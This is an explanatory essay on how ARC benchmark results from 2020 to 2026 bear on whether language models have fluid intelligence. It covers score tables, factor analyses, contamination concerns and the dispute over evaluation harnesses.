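Developers can also create their own practice data. Chollet chose tasks for which new data would be hard to generate, but *ARC-GEN* (2025) presents a program that generates data imitating ARC's. The private rules stay hidden, but a system can now practise on far more material than Chollet intended.

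The score also does not reflect how much computing a system used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, compares cost with performance and finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey treats this as support for Chollet's framework. But cost is different from priors or experience, and Chollet listed computing efficiency as a possible addition to his definition.

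### Do Gf and Gc exist in language models?

Psychologists found Gf and Gc by studying how people differ. A matrix puzzle measures Gf in people because most of them have had little practice at it. A language model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles and their solutions, so the same puzzle could measure something closer to Gc. Horn's hospital puzzle had the same ambiguity, but in that case one could ask whether the boy had learned algebra.

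Researchers have to repeat the analysis on models to find out whether the human factors apply to them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human intelligence. An exception is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). For the version published in 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models in March of that year from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, so they used 591 in the main analysis.

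They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The scores correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. However, the planned statistical model with four separate abilities produced impossible values. Besides the general factor, only a combined factor for knowledge and reading remained, and there was no separate factor for fluid reasoning.

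This may be because HellaSwag, one of the supposed Gf tests, is more closely related to knowledge than to reasoning in these models. The test involves choosing the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene. Scores on it correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two Gf tests, but at 0.83 to 0.86 with the tests of specialist knowledge.

Ilić and Gignac's results are weak evidence that models have no separate Gf, because the tests were poor measures of it. As they acknowledge, two of the three tested mathematical reasoning and none used matrix reasoning problems. The general factor is also hard to interpret, because models differ greatly in size and training. A larger model with more training tends to do better at everything, just as a ten-year-old does better than a six-year-old on almost any test. Model size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

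Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Eva Szodorai had concluded that the evidence favoured "artificial achievement", since developers train models for the kinds of task they are later tested on. Chollet makes essentially the same objection to measuring intelligence by skill that developers can produce with enough training.

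### Scoring models on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the human abilities as given and scored models on them. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed it, is a co-author. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

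| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

"A Definition of AGI" treats on-the-spot reasoning as its version of fluid intelligence (Gf). Scores for this ability rose more between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than scores for any other. Of the five skills it covers, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It earned half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and none for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). Induction and adaptation are the closest of the five to what Chollet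 wanted to test.

Hendrycks and colleagues had results for only two models, so they could not check whether the ten abilities are distinct in machines, and Ilić and Gignac's results give some reason to doubt that they are. The grading also depends partly on judgement, since anyone can set suitable questions and mark the answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies may train on material similar to the tests, and recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar ones. These changes guard against memorized answers, but a model could still have practised the method for answering them.

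Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it could not retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead in this way and advise reporting all ten scores. A LessWrong forum post, *a bad definition of agi*, argues that GPT-5 lacks something most people have. The author describes a model that made a change on request and, when asked later, said the change was a bad idea. The example is telling, but the author admits that the missing quality is hard to name, which makes it hard to test.

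The most fundamental disagreement is over whether knowledge should count. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are learned abilities that Chollet would leave out. ARC Prize, the organization that now runs his tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. By that standard, the most relevant abilities in the table are on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 7, and long-term memory storage, where it scored 0.

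## 2020–2026: whether language models show fluid intelligence

Between 2020 and 2026, the best scores on Chollet's tests rose from about 20% to 100%, even though his team twice introduced a harder test. The scores are not directly comparable, because they come from three tests and several sets of tasks. ARC Prize scores commercial models on semi-private tasks, which it does not publish but must send to the companies' servers. It scores contest entries on private tasks, which those companies never receive. Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it remembers between steps and which tools it can use.

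| Date | System | Test and task set | Harness or method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | Search over hand-written operations | about 20% |
| Early 2024 | Best contest system | ARC-AGI-1, private | Contest system | about 34% |
| Late 2024 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | Model retrained on each puzzle | 53.5% |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | No added harness | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computing |
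| Nov 2025 | Contest winner (NVARC) | ARC-AGI-2, private | Model retrained on each puzzle | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | No added harness | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
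| July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public | OpenAI's context features | 38.3% |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | OpenAI's context features | 99.9% |
| Dec 2026 | Contest winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | ARC-AGI-2, private | Offline contest system | 91.25% |

### Larger models, then o3

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test, the winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the demonstrations.

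By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. Chollet took this as evidence that scale adds knowledge but not fluid intelligence. Contest scores test that claim only indirectly, because entries had to run offline on modest hardware, which ruled out the largest models. The large models' own results support the claim more directly, since Chollet reported that GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024.

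Progress came when researchers let a system keep working on a puzzle after receiving it. One method, test-time training, adjusts the model itself. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, the system can hide one, train the model to predict it from the other two, and repeat with each demonstration in turn. The winning entry in the 2024 contest used this method and scored 53.5%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, left the model unchanged and had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle. He kept those that reproduced the demonstrations and solved about half of the public puzzles he tried.

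In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Chollet first put the cost at about $20 a puzzle; a person would solve one for about $5. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the model had seen the format before.

Chollet nevertheless changed his mind about what such systems could do. He called o3 a breakthrough, wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and guessed that it searched over chains of reasoning much as other systems search over programs. He did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. His team's *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that o3 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, were the first systems built on language models to show "non-zero fluid intelligence".

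### ARC-AGI-2: proposing, checking and revising

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but requires more reasoning steps, such as applying several rules in sequence. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle independently.

Many of the best systems of 2025 used what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop. In a common version, a model proposes a rule as a program, and software runs the program on the demonstrations. If an output is wrong, the software returns the error to the model, which revises the program. In the puzzle with the red and blue shapes, "move red down three rows" would fail this check, and the model would then try "move red towards blue until they touch". Once a program reproduces every demonstration, the software applies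 it to the test grid. The loop can expose a wrong rule without access to the answer, but not if the rule fits every demonstration.

The company Poetiq built a loop of this kind around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

The winning contest score rose even faster, from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the Grand Prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the Grand Prize winner.

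Similar scores can reflect very different amounts of prior knowledge. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Case and Danger took the opposite approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, using a program with no neural network and with Core Knowledge written in by hand. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By Chollet's definition, CompressARC's 20% could reflect more intelligence than a much higher score from a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

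### Contamination and unintended rules

Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning in 2025 was still tied to knowledge from training. In their view, reasoning models could reliably automate a kind of task only if their training data covered it well and the answers could be checked. They described human reasoning as not bound to knowledge in the same way. That contrast is probably too sharp, since practice and schooling also affect people's scores on reasoning tests, but people do seem to need far less exposure than models do.

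Their most specific evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A model receives each ARC grid as numbers, which ARC's public materials display as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

This is hard to explain unless the model had trained on ARC material. It may not have seen the test puzzles, or needed to. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. A private puzzle will then often resemble one the model has practised, which makes it a weaker test of fluid intelligence. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this had raised scores, or whether developers had done it deliberately.

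A model can also get the right answer from the wrong rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked o3 and other models for both the answer and the rule on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that are each based on one basic concept, such as inside and outside. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept far less often than people's did. For example, if the correct rule is to keep the largest shape, and that shape also happens to have the highest colour number, a model that keeps the shape with the highest number will be right until the largest shape in a puzzle has a lower number.

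When the grids were presented as images, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated their ability to abstract from images. Both results rely on the rules the models stated, which may not be the ones that produced their answers.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

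ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of short games on a 64 by 64 grid, each with several levels. One resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

To make practice less useful, the designers published only 25 games and kept 110 back, half of them semi-private and half fully private. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The designers also tried to ensure that pressing keys at random would almost never complete any level after the first.

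The designers tested candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model's score for the level is:

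(baseline moves ÷ model's moves)²

If the baseline is 20 moves, a model that takes 20 gets full credit, one that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5. A model might match the baseline on levels 1 and 2, take twice as many moves as the baseline on level 3, and then get stuck. Its score would be (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%.

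Moves stand in for experience in Chollet's formula. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes a player who finds the solution by trying everything. However, the score does not penalize thinking between moves or relying on what the player learned before the game began.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that its successor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the record of the game that it can draw on).

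ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, run with OpenAI's features and the highest reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, which makes this result more impressive. The ARC team had expected AI to keep using more moves than people, because even a model that solved a game would probably need to explore much more. The team now finds that once a frontier model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

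Astra was much less cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

The results of 4 December continued the trend. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's features, the first model to do so, and 70.3% with the standard harness. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with Google's features and 49.8% without them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. The research group Tufa Labs won the separate contest for open-source systems with 72.56%.

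### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that agents do best when they remember what they have done and that the harness had prevented this. In *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plan behind them, and that it deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

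OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize argues that a common harness lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, and the model has to decide what to write down for its next turn. The team thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with this setup.

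ARC Prize also distrusts harnesses tailored to the games, because the score may then reflect the designers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a harness that researchers at Duke University built using a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude models, the harness reached 99% on the public games. But its designers chose that method, much as Evans chose the method for his analogy program in the 1960s.

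OpenAI's features let the model keep its own earlier reasoning, as every human player could, but do not give it a method for playing the games. Testing with these features is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

Astra's score clearly depends on the model both with and without OpenAI's features, so the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far. With OpenAI's features, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%. Memory also matters, because Astra scored at least 96.7% with OpenAI's features at every reasoning setting but between 17.5% and 62.7% without them.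 A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, but that alone is no reason to deny that the model reasons.

### Reasoning or practice?

If fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems without a learned method, Astra's play is strong evidence that a language model has some. The games were private and came without stated rules, and random play could not solve them. Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out how each game worked. They record objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it invented, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

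The main alternative explanation is that the model had already learned most of the method in training. Developers had months to generate practice games in the style of the public ones, and readers could not tell from a move count whether a model had practised on such games. Under Chollet's definition, a player who had practised on 10,000 of them would deserve less credit than a newcomer with the same score.

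The scores do not establish that Astra had practised in this way. Its success on hidden games that differ from the public ones is evidence against the idea that it merely learned to play the 25 public games. But it may still have practised discovering the rules of grid games more broadly. The human players also had prior experience, including, in many cases, with video games, so a fair comparison depends on how much experience each side had. Outsiders cannot determine this for the models without knowing their training data.

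Success outside the games is relevant, because practice at grid games should not help much elsewhere. According to Faisal, the ARC team sees the same abilities, such as planning and exploration, in the games and in AI's recent results in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The proof makes it implausible that the models are good only at puzzles. But mathematics also meets the two conditions that Chollet and colleagues set in 2025 for reliable automation, because it has a vast written record and software can check a proof.

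The evidence therefore suggests that current models have some fluid intelligence, but it isn't enough to estimate how efficiently they learn when their training is counted as prior knowledge. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without practice games and comparing them on a new kind of task. If only the model that had practised did well, its training would be the main reason.

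ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to measure invention. Faisal describes tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. Such tasks may be harder to prepare for, but they will be harder to score too, because the designers cannot list every good idea in advance.
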